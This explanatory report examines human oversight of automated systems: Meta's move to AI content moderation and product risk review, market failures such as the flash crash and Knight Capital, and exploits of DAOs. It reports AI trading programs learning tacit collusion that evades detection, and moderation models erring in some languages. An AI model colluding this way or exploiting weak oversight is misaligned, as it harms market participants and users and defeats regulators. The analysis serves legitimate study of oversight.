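| Appeal | Software or a reviewer looked again | People have the final say if Meta disables an account, but not necessarily if it removes a post |
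| Policy change | People | People still write the rules, but Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of risk reviews for product changes |

### Fewer reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. One of those companies was Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those about appeals from users whose accounts were disabled and reports to the police.

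The company reported some good early results. In one test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. In another case, it stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer on its own. The change is also arguably humane, because moderators spend their days looking at violence and abuse, often for low pay.

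Soon afterwards, in May, Meta announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human reviews. Meta wanted to pass 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. One insider told the newspaper that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

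On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published more accounts from Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams" and said the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Users also now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Summaries of the report differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff left, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they lost half or two-thirds.

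The same report cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's sites in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose sixfold, from about 18 to 110. But the group can only count takedowns it hears about, and it may be hearing about more of them because it has become better known. Some of the accounts may also have broken the rules, and the 2026 count includes takedowns from before Meta's March announcement. The employees' statements are more direct evidence, though staff mostly hear about the cases that go wrong and have reason to oppose cuts to their own teams.

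### What 13 per cent fewer mistakes can hide

Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 per cent more violations. It had given the Financial Times the same two figures in June. Both figures could be correct even if everything the employees told the Guardian is true.

The average could hide a decline in some languages. In this invented example, human reviewers are wrong 10 per cent of the time in both English and Moroccan Arabic, while the AI makes fewer errors than they do in English and more in Moroccan Arabic.

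| Language | Share of decisions | Reviewers' error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Both together | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The overall error rate falls by 13 per cent, but the journalist in Brussels is now 50 per cent more likely to get a wrong decision.

Arabic is a realistic choice. EFF cites internal documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which reported that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. That software is several years old, and it isn't clear what the 77 per cent is a share of. Training data is a more current concern. EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired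 few annotators who spoke those languages.

Meta's systems now cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, far more than the roughly 80 languages they covered before. Even a mediocre model may be an improvement in a language that nobody at Meta could read. But coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Meta gave its 13 per cent as an average, without a figure for each language.

An average can also combine different kinds of error, such as removing harmless posts and leaving up harmful ones. If reviewers made 400 wrongful removals and missed 600 violations, and the AI made 520 wrongful removals and missed 350 violations, total mistakes would fall from 1,000 to 870, again 13 per cent fewer, even though wrongful removals rose by 30 per cent. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, this problem disappears, but deleting a joke still counts as much as deleting a warning about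 a massacre.

An AI with a lower error rate than human reviewers can still make more mistakes if it judges more posts. For example, reviewers who judge a million posts and get 10 per cent wrong make 100,000 mistakes, while an AI that judges two million and gets 8.7 per cent wrong makes 174,000.

Meta's regular reports give its claims some support that doesn't depend on these tests. They track enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the averages at around 91 and 92 per cent by the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from as much as 13 per cent to about 8 per cent, while Facebook's barely changed. Precision doesn't count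 the harmful posts that Meta leaves up, however, and these figures aren't broken down by language either.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

All these figures depend on someone's judgement of the right decision. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. It also trains the models on reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers tended to mistake Arabic news reports for propaganda, a model could learn to do the same and score well for agreeing with them.

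The standard for judging violations can change. In late 2025, several kinds of violation seemed to become more common on Meta's sites, largely because better-trained reviewers labelled the samples differently. Meta then began using AI to help measure how common violations are, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If similar models remove posts and check for missed ones, both may overlook the same posts.

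A faulty model can make the same mistake in every country within minutes, while a careless reviewer affects only their own share of the work. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. However, engineers can also correct a software error everywhere once they know about it.

### The right to more than an automated appeal

In the European Union, the journalist's appeal falls under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the main law on online platforms. Users can challenge almost any moderation decision, from a closed account to a hidden comment, and can also complain if a platform refuses to remove something they reported. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

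Griffin and Stallman argue for a systemic reading of the law, in which staff supervise the complaints system as a whole, although the most natural reading is that a person must look at each complaint. They rely partly on Recital 58 in the law's preamble, which requires human review of the "systems" rather than of individual complaints. They also argue that overworked moderators with strict quotas tend to accept whatever the software decided, so giving them millions more cases would mostly produce more cursory approvals.

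Under Griffin and Stallman's alternative, a smaller, better-paid staff would check representative samples of decisions. The staff would need to see why the software flagged a post, and their corrections would be used to train it further. Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose their whole account, who they say should generally be able to reach a human representative.

The legal side of this argument is weaker than the practical side. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 20(6) refers to "decisions". If software rejects the journalist's appeal and no person sees the appeal, that decision looks solely automated, however carefully staff supervise the system.

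The number of reviewers needed for individual review depends on how many people appeal. If users appealed a hypothetical ten million decisions a quarter and each took three minutes to review, the work would take 500,000 hours, or about 960 full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than Facebook's 15,000 moderators in early 2024. The real number could be much larger, because the law also covers complaints about posts that platforms leave up or show to fewer people.

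Sampling takes far less work. To measure an error rate of around 10 per cent to within about 1.3 percentage points, reviewers need to check roughly 2,000 random decisions in each language. Doing this every quarter in 100 languages would take 10,000 hours a quarter, or about 20 full-time reviewers, although finding qualified speakers of all 100 languages would be harder than paying them. These samples would reveal the kind of decline in Moroccan Arabic that an overall average conceals, but they would not restore the journalist's post.

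A platform could have people review both samples of its automated decisions and individual appeals, and Meta can afford to. Reviewing samples shows where the system goes wrong, while reviewing an appeal gives a particular person a remedy. If a company reviews only samples, most people get an automated answer to their appeal.

### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

The researcher Ben Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems in which a person formally makes the decision but in practice only rubber-stamps the software's proposals. A platform could satisfy the wording of Article 20(6) this way, by having a moderator click "confirm" every few seconds.

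As with permission requests in Claude Code, a high approval rate alone proves little about how well moderators review decisions. Their working conditions are more informative. A moderator who spends 20 seconds on a ten-minute video hasn't watched all of it. To review this case, a moderator must be able to read Moroccan Arabic, see the journalist's explanation and reverse the decision.

A platform could also test its reviewers. It could give two groups the same 100 appeals, already closed so that the test wouldn't affect any users, and tell one group that the AI recommended keeping every post down and the other that it recommended restoring every post. If the first group kept 95 posts down and the second only 10, the reviewers would mostly be following the recommendation. If both kept about 60 down, they would be judging the posts for themselves. Both groups could still be wrong, so the platform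 would also need some cases with well-established answers.

Meta's promise that people make the final decision when it disables an account needs this kind of evidence. The promise covers the cases that matter most to users, but if the remaining teams are as stretched as employees say, the people making these decisions are under the most pressure to approve quickly.

### What EFF and the Oversight Board want

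In July 2026, EFF published eight recommendations for companies and legislators. It wants automation to help human moderators, for instance by deciding which posts they see first, but not to replace them. EFF says companies should disclose when they use automation and audit it regularly for bias, particularly in languages with little training data and in conflict zones. They should also check their outside contractors against the same standards, and assess and report on how their moderation affects human rights. Users should be able to explain the context of a post, and a human moderator should decide their appeal promptly.

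EFF asks for the individual review that Griffin and Stallman consider impractical. They disagree mostly about posts, since both sides want a person involved when someone loses an account. EFF has the stronger case for users who need a remedy now, but its recommendation would achieve little if the moderators approved automated decisions without checking them.

The other recommendations are that legislators should not require automated moderation, openly or in effect, or dictate platforms' design choices to favour particular speech. For example, a law that gave platforms an hour to remove illegal posts would leave them little choice but to automate.

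The Oversight Board, a body of 20 experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, makes binding decisions on individual posts and recommendations that Meta must answer. Its co-chairs responded to the March announcement in Aswad, Carozza and colleagues' *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones, and to audit the models regularly on real decisions. Publishing error rates by language would help considerably to settle the dispute between Meta and its employees.

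In July, the Board published its first evaluation of language models, including one of Meta's. The models refused requests to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticise more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The study tested what chatbots will write, not how they moderate. Still, a model that often refuses to criticise a government might also be too quick to remove other people's criticism of it, so it would be sensible to test for this before letting a model moderate political posts.

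On 1 October, the Oversight Board began separate research on principles for moderation by language models, which it announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). One response came from CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism. It warned about coded language, such as a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that reads the emoji literally will leave such posts up, but removing every post that contains it would also delete harmless ones.

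According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has implemented 75 per cent of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Meta's own figure is 80 per cent of 326, but that includes recommendations it has only agreed to look into. The Board is a forum in Bovens's sense for particular posts, where Meta must obey it. It can ask for the test results but cannot force Meta to publish them.

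### Reviewing Meta's own products

For years, teams at Meta checked whether new features could violate privacy, harm children or spread harmful content before launching them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. An AI system would approve most changes, including critical algorithm updates, new safety features and changes to how people can share content.

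Product teams would answer a questionnaire, and the system would assess the risks from their answers. According to The Decoder, Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle complex cases, and that products in the EU would follow a separate process. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* notes that an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review product updates for privacy since 2012.

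The 90 per cent figure was a plan, and it does not show how many reviews software has since taken over. The share also matters less than how Meta decides which risks are low. The team that fills in the questionnaire usually wants to launch its product, so it has a reason to understate the risks. Even an honest team can only answer the questions it is asked. If a new sharing feature makes it easier to spread people's home addresses and no question covers that, the system could approve the feature without a person considering the problem.

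Errors in these reviews are also harder to discover than errors in moderation. The journalist in Brussels gets a notice when a post disappears, but nobody notifies the public when software approves a risky feature. People harmed months later may not know that the feature was the cause, and they cannot appeal the approval. Meta could catch some of these errors by having people recheck a random sample of approvals, including changes the system rated low-risk.

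### Why errors come to light

Human users are still Meta's best means of detecting moderation mistakes. The journalist can appeal, go to court, tell other journalists or take the dispute to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed platforms' refusals to remove reported hate speech. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 61 per cent of the Facebook decisions it reviewed and 74 per cent of the Instagram ones, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. People bring disputes when they think a platform is wrong, so these figures do not show how often Meta errs overall. The centre's rulings aren't binding, but they reveal mistakes that Meta's precision figures leave out.

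Complaints reveal some errors much better than others. People notice a deleted post, but they may never learn that Meta has been showing their posts to fewer people. People who don't know how to appeal, or don't have time to, aren't counted in the statistics. If software answers most appeals, people at Meta may never hear about a pattern that hundreds of users have reported.

Staff are another source of information, and automation directly reduces their number. Haugen worked at Meta, and so did the people who spoke to the Guardian. An AI moderator doesn't go to the press when its instructions seem wrong, so each team Meta replaces leaves fewer people inside the company who could tell the public about a problem.

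An agent-only network has neither of these groups. If Meta's systems moderated Moltbook and one removal in ten were wrong, few of the mistakes would lead to a complaint, since most agents' owners wouldn't know that a post had been removed. The operator would need people to check random samples of the posts its moderator removed and the posts it left up, rather than rely on appeals to find errors.

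## Electronic markets: trading programs, automatic halts and human rule-makers

In a busy electronic market, programs place most of the orders, faster than anyone could read them. Software also responds first to trouble, by rejecting an order or pausing trade. Participation and much of the enforcement are therefore automated, but people still own the programs and govern the market by writing its rules. Regulators have supervised markets like this for far longer than social networks of agents have existed, and the worst failures cost so much money that investigators reconstructed them second by second.

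### 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" began in a Chicago market for futures contracts called E-minis, whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated it together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings of the regulators' staff.

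At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Volume was a bad guide to how many contracts the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves, which Euromoney's *Securities trading* compares to a game of hot potato. Each resale added to the volume without placing the contract with anyone who wanted to keep it. Suppose the market trades 30,000 contracts a minute, so the program's sales target is 2,700. If resales double the volume to 60,000, the target rises to 5,400, even though there are no more lasting buyers than before.

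By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Duffy (2010), representing the exchange's owner, CME Group, told a Senate committee that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. People had written the rule for this pause in advance to stop a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price more than six points at once. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, and the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

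CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting buyers return. The timing supports this, although nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without the pause. It lasted five seconds, which was long enough for traders and their programs to place new orders but too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong.

The pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those securities' 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny because trading firms had left placeholder bids they never expected anyone to accept. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

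The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. This spared many investors large losses, but only trades at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price qualified, so an investor who had sold at a 59 per cent discount got nothing back.

### Five months to explain it, and five years to charge someone

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a full report after nearly five months, on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report placed the mutual fund's sale at the start of the sequence, when investors were already nervous about Europe. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

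Several market participants told Euromoney that the fund's sale had not caused the crash. The exchange argued that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it was running. The low share is a weak defence, because a program set to follow volume at 9 per cent would stay near that share however much damage it did. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but a later academic study found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

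Kirilenko and colleagues had better evidence than most because their data identified the account behind every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They sorted accounts by how they traded and found that the intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling also didn't change when prices collapsed. Once a large seller arrived, the programs' ordinary behaviour was enough to make the market fail without any malfunction. The regulators drew on an early version of the study, so it is not fully independent of the official account.

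In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. It was the first time regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash, according to Fortune (2015). Sarao had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders see false supply or demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

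Sarao also admitted in a civil settlement that he manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016). A court banned him from trading for life and ordered him to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and repaid profits. In 2020 a judge decided not to send him to jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

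Sarao's admission shows that he manipulated the market that day, but not that the crash depended on what he did. The authorities could hold him responsible for spoofing without settling what caused the crash. For that, they needed a rule against spoofing and records that led to his account.

### Rules written in advance

Regulators began adding safeguards before the crash had been fully explained. Two weeks after it, the SEC's chair described a plan to pause trading in any single share whose price moved too far. The first version paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that rose or fell by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2011 the exchanges proposed a fuller system of price bands, which block trades too far above or below the recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

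A price band works the same way whether a mutual fund, a high-frequency trader or a spoofer moved the price. A preset limit like this also becomes part of human oversight if people keep setting the threshold, studying what happens when prices reach it and revising it.

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give clients access to one. These brokers must have controls designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look erroneous or duplicate earlier orders. They must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Because a regulated broker is responsible for the orders sent through its connection, the exchange doesn't have to judge every client's program.

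Investigators also need to know who placed an order. E-mini traders cannot see each other's identities, but the exchange gives the CFTC records that identify each account. Share trading is spread across many venues, which made the 2010 records harder to assemble. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a combined record called the Consolidated Audit Trail, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators can still ask the broker who a customer is, which adds a step.

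### Knight Capital and the 97 emails

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in American shares, lost control of its order router on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

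Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once they added up to the full amount. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, without retesting Power Peg. So when the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

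The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 messages with the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The recipients could have acted on the information, but nobody was assigned to check for it.

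After the opening, senior staff noticed that something was wrong. A monitoring screen showed large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the holdings had come from. The screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse because Power Peg started running on those too.

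Even attentive people would have struggled to stop this in time. If the unwanted trades went through that account at a steady pace, the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic link between the limit and the router could have stopped the orders before anyone identified Power Peg as the cause. But people had time to prevent the fault before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a second technician checking the servers could have found the one that was missed, and that someone monitoring the emails could have caught the problem.

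Knight had strong financial reasons to avoid such a loss. Its shares fell by three-quarters in two days, and a rival, Getco, helped rescue it and later merged with it, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. The SEC's $12 million penalty, its first under Rule 15c3-5, was less than 3 per cent of the loss. Site terms now make agents' owners pay for their software's mistakes, as Knight did. This gives owners a reason to supervise their agents but doesn't ensure that they will do it well.

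The certification had not helped much either. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this did not certify that its controls complied. Knight had also missed a warning from a smaller loss in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without considering whether others could send erroneous orders.

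### 24 August 2015

Automatic halts can fail too, if they rely on bad information or if parts of a market stop while others keep trading. On 24 August 2015, American share prices fell steeply at the opening during a worldwide sell-off. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading in some shares partly by hand, particularly on volatile days. Five minutes after the scheduled start, it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to an SEC staff study summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

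Exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share, were trading before many of those shares had opened on their main exchange, so buyers could not easily tell what a fund was worth. Fund prices plunged, and the price bands set off 1,278 halts that day, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, had set orders to sell his clients' holdings if they fell by 15 per cent, but some sold only after falling 30 per cent.

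A commentary in Markets Media explains that trading in some shares and funds stopped repeatedly because it could resume after a pause before the new price bands were available. The next burst of trading could then set off another pause, and one fund went through this 11 times.

Meanwhile, a separate halt for the whole market never took effect, because it required the S&P 500 index to fall by 7 per cent and the official index fell by only 5.2 per cent. The threshold may have been sensible, but the software compared it with an index that still used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet started trading in New York. At current prices, the shares held by the largest fund tracking the index had fallen by 8 per cent.

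It is harder to prove that the halts made the disorder worse. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), consultants found that funds with more halts had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive, but funds in trouble may simply have been halted more often. A comparison of three funds tracking the S&P 500 gives stronger evidence. One was halted twice, and between the halts its gap grew to more than 250 times the usual size, compared with about six times for the other two. Their holdings cannot explain the difference, since all three tracked the same index, but the first fund may have been in difficulty before its first halt. The halts probably added to the disorder without starting it.

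People then took 17 months to correct the rule. In January 2017 the SEC approved a change that keeps trading in a halted share or fund closed until its main exchange has reopened it (Federal Register, 2017). In March 2020 the market-wide halt took effect four times. The exchanges and their industry advisers concluded in the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had worked as intended. Because the exchanges were assessing their own rule, this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

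### Programs that learn not to compete

Price bands and order checks look for sudden movements and obvious errors, so they would miss programs that learn to limit their trading in a way that raises profits for all of them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which several programs had private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade on it. A large order earns more at first but moves the price, which leaves less profit for everyone. The programs learned to trade cautiously and made more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

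In one version of this behaviour, the threat of retaliation keeps orders small. Suppose, with invented figures, that two programs each earn 10 a round from small orders and 6 from large ones. If only one places a large order, it earns 13 and the other earns 4. But if the other retaliates with large orders for the next two rounds, both earn 6 in each, and the first program has 25 after three rounds instead of 30. A program that only tries to increase its own profit can therefore learn that small orders pay better.

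In the other version, which involves no threat, a program may lose money on a large order through bad luck and stop placing them. This is more likely when other trading is erratic, because the results of large orders then vary more. Having stopped, the program never corrects its low estimate of what large orders earn. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious.

Accountability is difficult in this case because complete records may not be enough. Investigators of a human cartel look for messages or meetings, and American law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement. Here they would find a series of small, lawful orders, and the owners might truthfully say they knew nothing about any cooperation. A regulator could learn more by running a copy of the program against an unusually aggressive rival to see whether the program retaliates, though this would not detect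 programs that had merely become too cautious.

The simulation used fairly simple learning programs in a simplified market, so it does not show how often this happens in real trading. But it shows that a rule against instructing programs to collude would be inadequate, because each owner could obey it and still profit from the result.

### What an agent-only forum lacks

None of the people responsible for these markets could follow events as they happened. Automatic halts limited some of the damage but did not hold anyone accountable. Identified accounts and stored records helped the authorities pursue Sarao, and the broker's duty gave the SEC grounds to penalise Knight. Both cases also required a regulator with the power to demand evidence.

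| Feature of markets | What it provides | Position on a forum like Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic halts | Time for traders to respond to an extreme price | A cap on posts could stop a flood, but one harmful post may not change any number the software measures |
| Brokers that must check orders | A regulated firm that answers for what it lets through | Agents connect directly, with no separate firm checking their posts |
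| Account records available to regulators | A route from an order to a customer, even years later | An agent's records may lead only to a disposable account on X |
| Cancelled trades | Money back for some of those affected | The operator can delete a post but not the copies |
| Public regulators | Investigations, penalties and revised rules | The operator writes the site's rules, and no specialist regulator reviews them |

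Halts would be the easiest of these features to copy and probably the least sufficient. A pause can help a market without any human decision, because a low price attracts buyers. After a forum pauses for five seconds, or even five hours, its agents may return with the same instructions and repeat the same false accusation. Pausing a forum is useful mainly if a person reviews the post, or changes what the agents can do, before it reopens.

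The broker's duty would be more valuable. A legislature could require a forum's operator to check each owner's identity, limit the total number of posts from all of an owner's agents, and hold back near-identical posts. Unlike a cap on each agent, a limit on the total would still work if an owner spread posts over many agents. A named executive could certify the controls every year, preferably with results from planted test posts, because Knight's certificate was defective and nobody at the firm noticed.

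These measures would do less for the person whose address an agent published. A broker's software can compare an order with a credit limit, but deciding whether a post exposes someone to harm often requires context, such as whether an address belongs to a private house or a restaurant. Market regulators can leave much of the first response to software because prices and holdings are already numbers. A forum's operator would have to pay people to make more of the judgements.

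## Organisations governed by code: The DAO and its successors

When a trading rule failed, regulators and exchanges could change it because people still governed the market. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses software for part of its governance. Its members vote on proposals, and a program carries out those they approve, including changes to the organisation's own rules. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, so no single owner can secretly alter the program.

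Members vote with tokens, digital units that anyone can usually buy, so richer members can have more votes. A proposal typically contains the exact instructions the program will follow. If members vote to pay a designer 1,000 tokens, the program sends the tokens. A company treasurer who discovered that the designer didn't exist could refuse to pay, but a DAO has no such official unless its founders created one.

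### The DAO in 2016

The best-known example, The DAO, was an investment fund on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. In April and May 2016 it sold tokens for about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Its founders had appointed "curators" who had to approve anyone receiving money from the fund, so people could still refuse an ordinary payment.

On 17 June an attacker took money through the exit procedure, which didn't need the curators' approval. This procedure let a member who disagreed with the majority split off and move their share into a new "child DAO". Ethereum's co-founder Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), posted that day, that the attacker called the split function again from inside itself. The program moved a member's ether before recording that the share was gone, and a step in between ran the attacker's own program, which started another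 split. A member with 100 ether could therefore take 100 repeatedly. The attacker drained about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

The DAO's code blocked withdrawals from a new child DAO for about four weeks, which gave people time to act. Friendly hackers used the same flaw to move the remaining ether, originally worth about $100 million, out of the attacker's reach, according to Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by computer scientists.

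Developers also wrote a "soft fork", a version of Ethereum's software that would refuse to move the stolen ether. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016) asked the network in *DAO Wars* to decide whether to adopt it. Miners, whose computers added transactions to the ledger, could vote for or against the soft fork through a setting in their software.

Two days before the soft fork was due to start, reviewers found a flaw in it. Ethereum charges a fee for computation, but Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that the new code would let people run large computations for free. Computers had to run a transaction to check whether it touched the stolen ether, and if it did, they discarded it without charging. An attacker could have used this to clog the network. With a shorter waiting period, developers might have released the faulty fork before anyone had examined it.

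They turned to a "hard fork", which would change the ledger and move The DAO's ether to a program from which members could reclaim it. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced that an informal poll, weighted by how much ether people held, would decide the default setting in Geth, a widely used version of the software. Holders of about 87 per cent of the ether in the poll supported the fork, but the poll covered only about 5.5 per cent of all ether.

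The hard fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. Most users adopted it, but a minority kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

### Who had the right to override the code?

Opponents of the fork argued that "code is law". Under The DAO's terms, its code prevailed over any description of it in ordinary language, and in an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the withdrawals a legitimate use of the code. Many opponents had no sympathy for the attacker but worried that if users could reverse one transaction, governments and other powerful groups would demand more reversals.

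Supporters replied that members never meant to let one person empty the fund, and that a programming error is poor evidence of what people agreed to. Their argument is stronger on fairness to the members, but the opponents' worry about precedent was also reasonable, as later events on other networks suggest.

No single group could have rewritten the ledger. Developers wrote the new software and set its default, miners and other operators decided whether to run it, and exchanges and users decided which version of ether they would accept as money. They had no written authority to reverse a theft and relied on their freedom to choose their own software. Those who disagreed could keep the old ledger. But the poll's low turnout and the default setting make it hard to say how many users actively chose the fork and how many just installed an update.

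The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* describes the episode as the start of Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. These people could correct the system, but nobody could require them to do so or to explain a refusal. Someone who had a small sum stolen that same week would have had little hope of a fork to recover it.

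### Beanstalk and the delay that came too early

Beanstalk, an organisation on Ethereum that issued a currency meant to be worth one dollar, lost its assets on 17 April 2022 before anyone could respond. According to Halborn's *Explained*, Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it. The attacker submitted two proposals to transfer Beanstalk's assets, mostly to the attacker, and waited a day.

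The attacker then took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the network cancels the whole transaction, so lenders need no collateral. The attacker borrowed more than a billion dollars, used it to gain a two-thirds majority, passed and executed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the lenders, all in one transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

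Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the program worked as written. It counted the votes people held at that instant, regardless of how long they had held them or would keep them. Responsibility for catching this weakness is disputed. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the firm that audited Beanstalk said the code in use differed from the code it had checked, and the developers rejected that account.

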